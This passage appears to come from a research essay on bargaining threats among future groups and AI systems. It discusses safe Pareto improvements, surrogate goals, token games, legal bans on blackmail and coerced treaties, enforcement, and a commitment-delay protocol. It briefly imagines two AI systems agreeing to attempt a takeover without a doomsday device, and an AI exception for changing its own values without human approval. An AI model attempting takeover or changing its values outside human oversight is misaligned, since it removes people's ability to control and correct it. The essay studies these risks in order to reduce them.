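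The models are also old. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, two years before the paper, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations behind current models. Newer models might follow a simple prompt better, but they might also notice sooner that burned money hurts nobody they work for. Another limitation is that a target can often do more than give in or refuse. A restaurant owner could answer rumours with advertising, for example, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

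### Improvements that don't depend on a forecast

A deal is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one side better off and none worse off. To tell whether a proposed deal meets this standard, the parties normally have to know what would happen without it. If each side is confident that the other will give in, both may reject any compromise as worse than what they expect to get.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem because it leaves no party worse off, and some better off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022. In their model, each side sends a representative, and the sides can agree to give their representatives goals that differ from the sides' own. The sides don't need to know which result to expect if the representatives behave as they would have with their original instructions and every possible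 result is at least as good for everyone as the one it replaces. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the sides don't have to agree on what would be fair.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) assumes that players ignore any option that is always worse for them than some other option. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and in the scale of the payoffs.

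Sauerberg and Oesterheld also point out that it may be hard to show that a representative really has its new goals, especially if people make the decisions in their heads. They therefore study promises that others can check afterwards, including promises about a token game, in which players choose moves that have no effect in themselves and then take real actions that depend on those moves.

In one example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. If both announce, they share control. If only one sends its navy, that country wins. If both send their navies, they fight. In the token game, each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have agreed beforehand what they will do next.

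| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose to announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One chooses the navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose the navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The improvement in the middle row comes from an option that neither country would normally use, which is to claim the entire seaway, including the other's own waters. If both did so, one by navy and the other by announcement, the first would get 8 and the second −1. Their total of 7 is the most they can get without one of them taking a large loss. Neither would do this alone, because a country always does better by announcing a claim to just the disputed part. In the token game, they draw lots for the 8. A two-thirds chance for one and a one-third chance for the other gives them 5 and 2 on average.

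If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide whether to fight or share control, so they go to war only half the time. Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2, so the countries have the same incentives as before. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4.) If each country expected to win 5, they couldn't agree on a fixed division instead, because no division would give both that much.

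Token games can't redirect A's threat, however. In the running example, the groups already get the full 100 units between them if A makes no threat or if B concedes, so a token game can't improve either outcome for one group without making it worse for the other. B's payoffs of 50 and 30 must therefore stay the same. Since a token game has to change B's payoffs by multiplying them all by one number and adding another, B's payoff of −10 must stay the same too.

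If the groups merely agreed that A would burn 5 units instead of doing the harm, B would have nothing to fear and would always refuse. A surrogate goal works only because the agent that makes the decision behaves as if it had something to fear.

### How often such improvements exist

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players of a token game also destroy some of their own payoffs, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders. To compare several kinds of scheme, they generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. The table shows the percentage of games in which each kind offered an SPI.

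| Kind of scheme | Any SPI | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and have the same favourite | Both can gain but have different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one fixed result | 7.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game, players can destroy payoffs | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Changing the representatives' goals | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
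| Changing their goals, with payments | 12.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

Payments make token games useful in many more games, but in about 70 per cent of the games they help, only one player can gain. Changing the representatives' goals helps less often, but when it does, the players almost always favour the same change. The games had random payoffs, unlike real disputes, so these percentages are better for comparing schemes than for predicting how often they would work in practice. Token games fail against A's threat even with payments, for the same reason as before.

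Contracts with outsiders work in almost every game where the players' interests aren't directly opposed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a version of chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. Before playing, the drivers sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose "straight". They then choose using tokens. If both choose the "straight" token, they settle on an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay the outsider 24, so each still ends up with −9. If the outsider expects each driver to choose "straight" one time in six, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the drivers share the price.

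For A and B, the contract would have to turn an executed threat into a payment. B would need to hand over 60 units, but it owns only 50 plus its share of the sale price. The scheme assumes that the players can always pay, so it is likely to fail when a threat does more harm than the target's whole wealth could cover.

### Renegotiating after talks fail

The parties can also keep their original demands and agree to reconsider if the demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems whose incompatible demands set off a doomsday device. Each system could add the same instruction to renegotiate if the other does too and, if the talks fail, to propose that both attempt a takeover without the device. The resulting conflict would be less destructive. The systems could also agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

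A generous second deal would reward large demands in the first round, so DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) propose limiting how generous it can be. As the Center explains it, each side agrees to fall back only to outcomes that give the other side no more than it would have got by giving in completely. Under this scheme, neither side ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand.

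In the numerical example, A demands 20 units and B insists that each group keep its own 50. The fallback could give each group what it would have if it gave in, which is 50 units for A and 30 for B, with the disputed 20 going to waste. Both groups prefer this to an executed threat, and neither can do better by holding out than by giving in. The 20 units are lost so that stubbornness isn't rewarded, but even if B refuses every time, the future never becomes worse than nothing by B's values.

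### Why a party might decline

But the fallback changes A's incentives. A used to risk 5 units by making a binding threat, but now it gets 50 even if B refuses, so it loses nothing by trying. If A would have made the demand anyway, the scheme saves B from the harm. But if A would have left B alone because B was known for refusing, the scheme reduces B's score from 50 to 30. B should join only if the scheme doesn't encourage A to make demands.

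The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda gives two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. A party can satisfy the first and violate the second. For example, an AI system might demand 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected the other side to take part, and it would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known otherwise.

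Participation independence guarantees that joining doesn't weaken B's bargaining position against the A it actually meets, but it doesn't guarantee that A would have made the same demands if nobody had expected such schemes. The second guarantee seems closer to what B needs if the worry is that less harmful conflict will lead to more threats. The Center says the argument for it is less clear, and treats the choice between the two as an open question.

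Kovařík, whom the Center cites on this point, objects that these schemes are usually framed unrealistically, because the parties may know about a scheme and adjust to it long before they negotiate. With surrogate goals, B's leaders know that burning does B no real harm, so they would like an agent that always refuses. It would leave them with 50 after every surrogate threat, compared with an average of 34 from the agent that refuses one demand in five. This may happen even without planning, since if groups with stubborn agents do better, other groups may copy them without knowing why they succeed. But once A realises that surrogate threats no longer work, it has a reason to go back to threatening real harm.

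One reply is to adopt the surrogate goal first and leave every later decision to the agent that has it. That agent really minds the surrogate threat, so it has no reason to be more stubborn than B would have been. The reply is weaker if B keeps some decisions for itself. Oesterheld, whom the agenda quotes, imagines that he plans to have an AI system manage his resources in twenty years. If he meanwhile trains his systems differently because he expects to use surrogate goals, he has already changed how they will bargain.

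The parties may also prefer different schemes, which creates a new bargaining problem. A might want a fallback in which B gives up 15 units, while B might want one in which both keep almost everything. The limit on fallback offers helps here too. If each side offers a set of outcomes that respect the limit, the two can settle on one that appears in both sets.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side will prefer to join such a scheme. The Center lists the assumptions it would most like to relax:

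- **The parties commit independently.** The proof doesn't cover a party that tries to influence the other by committing first. Unpublished work by the Center suggests that the main argument may survive without this assumption, but it hasn't confirmed this.
- **Outsiders don't punish those who join.** If A offers B a fallback only when B doesn't bargain harder against participants, B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But parties may rely on cruder information, such as whether the other side uses these schemes at all, and a group that stays out may be tougher on those that join.
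- **Each side can check what the other would have done.** B has to verify that A would have made the same demand if B had stayed out. With a surrogate goal, it might be enough for A to verify that the agent has the goal and full control.

The Center also says that one of the published procedures needs changing because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

Oesterheld raises a different problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification. An SPI makes everyone better off than they would have been under some set of default strategies, but that doesn't mean they should choose it over strategies outside that set. In the example, a surrogate goal raises B's average from 22 to 34 if B's agent concedes four times out of five. But if A can reliably predict B and respond to its policy, B could get 50 by always refusing. B then needs a reason to compare the surrogate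 goal with its old policy of conceding rather than with refusal.

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding improvements on any strategy, so that B would have no special default to justify. Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision into stages, in which B first adopts the surrogate goal and only then decides how often to concede. If B's agent decides to refuse everything, the surrogate goal still limits the damage if A has bound itself anyway. On this view, redirection is a safeguard for any bargaining policy that might fail, including refusal, as long as A goes along with it.

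### Commitments that close off the option

The Center expects AI systems advanced enough to cause catastrophic conflict to use SPIs by default, but it isn't confident enough to ignore the issue. A party that makes careless commitments may rule out SPIs. For example, if A has already committed to doing the real harm after any refusal, it can't accept a surrogate threat from an agent that B creates later. So surrogate goals arguably work only if the parties adopt them before making other commitments about bargaining.

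Even a sensible precaution could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. In one of the Center's examples, developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available. But A would still have to believe that the system was using the exception honestly, and the developers would have to write it so that the system couldn't use it to justify other changes.

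The Center plans to test whether current language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Its researchers have informally found that the models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. The researchers want to focus on clear mistakes of this kind, because training models to be wary of commitments in general could delay the commitments that SPIs require.

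## Why laws and agreements against threats are hard to make

A target can refuse or redirect threats by itself, but groups that expect to share the future could also agree to forbid threats, as societies already forbid some of them. Threatening violence is often a crime, and most legal systems recognise duress, which can release people from contracts they signed because they had no reasonable alternative. But Moorhouse and MacAskill observe in the Forethought essay that no legal system so far excludes the kind of threat that could destroy much of the future's value, which they take as a sign that it may be very hard to define objectively what to forbid. They also think it isn't obvious that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

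### What the law already forbids

A threat is usually wrong if the threatened act would be wrong, and permissible if the act would be permissible. *Blackmail* (Berman, 2011) names the main combinations of wrong or permissible threats and acts.

| | The threatened act is permissible | The threatened act is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening it is permissible | Bargaining | Rare, but nuclear deterrence may be an example |
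| Threatening it is wrong | Blackmail | Extortion |

Blackmail has long puzzled lawyers. Suppose someone finds out that a man is cheating on his wife. The person may legally tell the wife, but commits a crime by demanding $10,000 from the husband to keep quiet. Yet the deal looks like an ordinary purchase, in which the husband buys silence.

A's threat is extortion if the thing B hates is unlawful, and blackmail if it is lawful. In a compromise future, groups would presumably have wide freedom to use their own resources, so much of what one group hates would be lawful. Threatening to do it would then be blackmail, and it is harder to explain why blackmail should be a crime than why extortion should.

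Some theorists say blackmail wastes resources, or that allowing it would encourage fraud and invasions of privacy. Berman instead treats it as a form of coercion. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, traces the hardest cases to people's intuition that someone who inflicts a harm is culpable if inflicting it was his purpose, even if he reasonably believed it was the lesser evil. Westen thinks lawmakers misapply this intuition, but expects blackmail to remain a crime until someone convinces them of that.

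Under international law before the First World War, a treaty was binding even if one side had signed it under threat of invasion. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, quoted in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025), reasoned that if a state couldn't rely on its enemy to keep a peace agreement, it could make itself safe only by destroying the enemy.

States began to abandon this view after they outlawed war in a 1928 pact. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter (FCDO 1980). A void treaty never had any legal force, whether or not the victim objects. Rasmussen explains that this rule was meant to give states less reason to start wars, as well as to protect the victim's consent.

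"Force" in Article 52 means armed force. The Soviet bloc and countries of the Global South wanted to include economic and political pressure, but most industrialised democracies opposed this, and the conference adopted a non-binding declaration against other kinds of pressure instead. Syria later announced that it read the article as covering every kind of coercion, including psychological coercion. Sweden replied that the meaning should depend on practice under the Charter. The article probably wouldn't cover A's threat, because A attacks nobody and only uses its own resources to make something B hates.

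Rasmussen finds that peace treaties since 1945 have overwhelmingly followed the rule, and wars of conquest have become rarer. This suggests that a ban on one clearly defined kind of threat can hold fairly well, although states may have had other reasons to fight fewer of these wars.

### Worse off than what?

A general law against threats would have to specify the default to compare them with, which philosophers who write about coercion call the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robber or a drug company could say "your money or your life", and from the company it might be a life-saving offer.

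In an influential 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. He saw that "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Suppose a slave owner who regularly beats a slave promises to spare him today if he performs some task. This is an offer under the first meaning but a threat under the second. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

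Other philosophers have proposed different tests for telling threats from offers. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's test because a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on his test a company that cuts off people who don't pay seems to be coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* report that Gorr accepted a similar result. If Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to give it up for a fee, Gorr would call the offer coercive.

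Alan Wertheimer, drawing on American court decisions, compared the threatened outcome with how well off the recipient ought to be. Often this means asking whether the threatener would violate the recipient's rights. His test works when people already agree about rights, but groups with different values may not. Bob thinks nobody has a right to mistreat animals, while Alice may think she can do as she likes with hers. A court that took either side would be settling a moral dispute that the compromise was supposed to leave open.

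Grant Lamond avoided baselines by looking at the threatener's intention. He thought the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something because the other person doesn't want it. This describes A well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a host who seats a social rival between two bores also acts because the rival won't like it, yet hardly needs a special moral justification. A ban could exempt trivial harms, but a group that can change its own motives would be harder to deal with.

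### Threatening, withholding and offering to stop

A could obtain 20 units from B in at least three ways:

- **Threatening harm:** A has no interest in what B hates, but will spend 5 units producing it unless B pays.
- **Declining to help:** A could spend 5 units on something worth 60 to B, but won't do so unless B pays.
- **Offering to stop:** A sincerely wants what B hates. Producing it uses 5 units and is worth 10 to A, so A comes out 5 ahead. It offers to give this up if B pays.

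| | If B refuses | If B pays 20 units | If B had no feelings about the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threatens harm | A 45, B −10 | A 70, B 30 | A would do nothing |
| A declines to help | A 50, B 50 | A 65, B 90 | A would do nothing |
| A offers to stop | A 55, B −10 | A 70, B 30 | A would produce it anyway |

A law against refusing to help unless paid would forbid ordinary selling. But if all such refusals were legal, a passer-by could, for example, demand a fortune to rescue a drowning person, even when the rescue is easy and riskless. Under Wertheimer's test, this demand is a threat only if the drowning person has a right to be rescued.

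A can also gain the power to withhold help by interfering with B earlier. In an example from David Zimmerman, an employer offers very low pay to a destitute person on an island. The person would do better elsewhere but can't leave, because the employer prevents anyone from building boats. A could also buy up everything B needs and then refuse to sell it. Applying a ban on threats would therefore require finding out how B came to need A's help.

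When A offers to stop producing something B hates in return for payment, B faces the same scores as under a threat. But forbidding the payment would make both groups worse off. A would keep producing it, leaving B with −10 and the two groups with a total of 45 units of value instead of 100. The law could instead forbid the activity itself, but A would then lose something it sincerely values and get nothing in return. So it seems best to forbid threats but allow offers to stop, and to tell them apart by asking what A would do if B didn't care either way.

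### How a threat becomes a sincere preference

If A expects a ban on threats, it can get around the ban by rewriting its own preferences until it enjoys what B hates. It can then truthfully say that it would produce what B hates anyway, and offer to stop for 20 units. This offer is legal, but B is in the same position as before.

A court would therefore have to judge why A has its preferences. It could look at when A changed, whether A had been studying B's dislikes, and what A's leaders said at the time. If A wanted to do the harm only when B refused to pay, the court would have good reason to be suspicious, because few groups would acquire such a preference by accident. A desire to do it whether or not B paid would be much harder to challenge. A's leaders could raise a new generation to have that desire, and a court that punished those people, who might know nothing of the plan, would be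 punishing them for their sincere values.

A ban could also increase the harm if it pushed threateners towards this method. The original A would drop its threat if it learned in time that B was determined to refuse, but an A that enjoys the result will produce it unless someone offers it enough not to.

A law forbidding groups to change their preferences for strategic reasons would also forbid surrogate goals, which a target adopts to influence what others threaten. The law could exempt changes that reduce harm, but a court would then have to decide whose values determine what counts as harm.

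### Banning the harmful act itself

Groups could avoid having to judge motives by banning certain acts outright. Alice would then break the law by mistreating animals, whether she did it for leverage or for pleasure. This approach is most promising for things that nearly every moral view counts as bad, such as severe suffering. It would cover many of the worst threats, although groups might still disagree about which unfamiliar minds can suffer.

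A law that banned only what all groups regard as bad would leave group A free to threaten group B with anything that only B hates. Closing that gap would require banning whatever any group regards as bad, which would give each group a veto over what the others do. Groups would also have a reason to exaggerate their dislikes, or acquire new ones, to make others stop what they were doing.

If a majority decided instead, it could ban things that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. The Forethought essay points out that most rich countries criminalise distributing MDMA and psychedelics, which are arguably not very harmful to society and which a minority values highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill list majority rule among the ways a society could close off the most valuable futures. A very broad ban on threats could therefore destroy some of the value it was meant to protect.

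### Who would agree to a ban

Even if everyone accepted a definition, A would have a reason to vote against the ban. Under Nash's formula, A gets 77.5 units with its threat and 50 without it. A might still accept a ban in exchange for payment, because threats sometimes fail. Suppose talks break down one time in ten and A then does the harm. Without a ban, the groups can expect

A: 0.9 × 77.5 + 0.1 × 45 = 74.25

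B: 0.9 × 22.5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 19.25

With a ban, each has 50 units. A would therefore sign for any payment above 24.25, and B would pay up to 30.75. Such a deal would prevent the harm, but B would give up about as much as it would have conceded to the threat. Other groups might then acquire new threats in order to be paid to sign.

Equally powerful groups have a better reason to agree to ban threats than unequal groups do. Their threats cancel out in a deal anyway, so neither group loses by giving them up, and a ban removes the risk that both carry them out. But each group has to be sure that the other will comply, and a group that signs while it is weak may want to leave once it becomes strong.

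The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why people may support a coercive law that also applies to them. They may want it to apply to everyone else, which is practical only if it applies to everyone. They may also want to reassure others who would otherwise be wary of dealing with them. The second reason could persuade even A to support a law against threats, if groups that fear A's threats would otherwise hide what they value or refuse to trade with it.

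### Who would enforce it

A ban on all threats would forbid its own enforcement, because warning that violators will be prosecuted is itself a threat. The law would need exceptions, like those in the rule against treaties procured by force. Rasmussen explains that such a treaty is not necessarily void if the force was lawful self-defence or the UN Security Council had authorised it. But somebody has to decide who is defending and who is attacking, and an invader may claim to be defending, as Russia did when it gave self-defence as one of its reasons for invading Ukraine.

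An enforcer can punish A by taking its resources and putting them to other uses, without creating anything that A regards as terrible. But it has to catch enough threats. Suppose B always concedes 27.5 units, and whenever the enforcer detects a threat, it returns the concession to B and takes all 50 of A's own units. The enforcer must then detect more than 27.5 / (27.5 + 50), or about 35 per cent, of A's threats for A to lose on average. B might not help with detection, because A can also threaten to do the harm if B reports the threat.

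Fines can't deter a threatener that no longer responds to incentives. If A has handed its resources to a successor that will carry out the threat regardless, the enforcer must be able to stop the successor by force, wherever it is. An enforcer able to do this to any group could also make its own demands, and nobody could stop it. Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentration of power as another major obstacle to a good compromise future. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct moral view and can trade on its behalf.

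Groups could share the work of enforcement instead. After Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, the United States refused to recognise the puppet state Japan set up there, and the League of Nations declared that its members had a duty not to recognise gains made this way. This required no world army, but Japan kept control of Manchuria until 1945. Refusing recognition would hurt A more if A needed others to accept its ownership of B's resources or buy them from it, and less if A could use the resources itself.

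The Vienna Convention also leaves a lot to the states involved. Under the text published by the FCDO, a state that considers a treaty invalid has to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects and they don't find a solution within twelve months, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation commission, whose findings are not binding. Only disputes about the most fundamental rules of international law can go to the International Court of Justice without everyone's consent.

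### Agreeing before the groups know who is strong

A's objection to a ban depends on knowing that it is A. Suppose the groups negotiate earlier, when each thinks it is equally likely to end up in A's position or in B's. If threats always succeeded, each could expect the average of 77.5 and 22.5, which is 50, the same as under a ban. If one threat in ten failed, each could expect only 46.75. Both would then prefer a ban that used up less than 3.25 units per group, and groups that dislike risk would accept one that used up more.

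The Forethought essay notes that people today don't know what they would want after long reflection, so they might agree now to procedures they would reject later. This is one reason to seek agreements early. Another is that most people today could satisfy many of their wants with modest resources. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants may be ones for which more is always better, so they may demand much more in exchange for giving up an advantage.

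But everyone today knows something about their future position. People who care intensely about suffering can already see that they would be easy to threaten, and a ruthless group may expect to do the threatening. Some of the parties who will matter don't exist yet. Those who sign would also have to stay bound after they learn how strong they are, which raises the problem of enforcement again. And an agreement that is hard to leave could lock in a bad definition of a threat.

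### Refusing to enforce certain contracts

A more modest measure would be to stop courts from enforcing contracts that bind somebody to do harm. If A had promised to pay an outsider 6 units if A backs down, the promise would no longer make A's threat believable, because no court would enforce it. Courts wouldn't have to punish anybody, and no group would have to become stronger than the rest.

If courts refused to enforce contracts that commit someone to carrying out a threat, they would still have to tell such contracts from useful ones. A mortgage lets a bank take someone's house if they don't repay the loan, and an alliance may bind its members to retaliate against an attacker. The refusal also wouldn't affect commitments made through a reputation, a change of preferences, or a program that moves resources without a court's involvement.

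Courts could also refuse to enforce the target's promise to pay, much as Article 52 does. If A knows that B's promise is worthless, A has less reason to threaten B. A could demand immediate payment instead, but under the Vienna Convention, a state that has acted on a treaty that is void because of coercion can require the other party to restore the earlier situation as far as possible. The state responsible for the coercion has no such right.

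The danger is that A may already be bound to carry out its threat. B would rather give up 20 units and keep 30, but A won't accept a concession that the courts will reverse. A therefore does the harm, and B is left with −10. Burlamaqui had the same worry about peace treaties.

Rasmussen argues for keeping the rule anyway, for three reasons. Concessions encourage the extorter to threaten again, as when the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 failed to prevent Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An exception for one aggressor would also encourage others. Finally, the rule deters better if no state has recently got away with breaking it, because then nobody knows how hard it would be to do so.

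These are the arguments for refusing to concede, extended to a law that binds everyone. B's refusal is easier to believe under such a law than under a private policy if the law leaves B no valid way to concede. But like a private policy, the law helps B on average only if it deters enough threats.

### A compulsory delay before commitments bind

Another proposal, the Boomerang protocol, aims to prevent clashes between commitments that two parties make before seeing each other's. It needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. The main rules are:

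- Every commitment has a fixed waiting period, during which its maker can still withdraw it.
- Before the period ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and opens it afterwards.
- Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the maker can't safely use an early announcement to put pressure on others.
- A party whose waiting period ends later can make its decision depend on the earlier party's decision, but the earlier party normally can't do the reverse.

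Suppose two drivers in a game of chicken commit themselves to going straight, one second apart. A crash would give each driver −100. If only one swerves, he gets −20 and the other gets 10. The later driver submits a decision to withdraw his commitment if the earlier driver doesn't withdraw his. The earlier driver keeps his commitment, so the later one swerves and they avoid the crash.

A further rule lets the earlier driver make his decision depend on a later offer, if the other driver permits it. The later driver could then propose that they both stop, and that he pay the earlier driver 1 unit and publicly admit that the earlier driver is tougher. The earlier driver would get 11 and the later one −1, which is better for both.

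The protocol could prevent the harm that follows when A binds itself to a threat at the same time as B binds itself to refuse. But it favours whoever publishes first, so B still has to publish before A, although publishing second now leaves B with 22.5 instead of −10. The protocol could give refusals priority over threats, but then somebody would have to decide which commitments are threats.

The later party can also refuse to back down, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also stop honest parties from building good reputations. Another loophole is to announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to submit it in sealed form. If the agent never reveals how it sealed the decision, nobody can prove they knew the decision early, so nobody can cancel the commitment.

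The largest difficulty is getting everyone to use the system. A can avoid the delay by committing itself elsewhere, or by changing its preferences without publishing the change. Other parties could penalise commitments made outside the system, but each would prefer to leave that to somebody else. The system would probably be easiest to adopt early, before any party has an advantage in making ruthless commitments, because a party with that advantage would oppose it.
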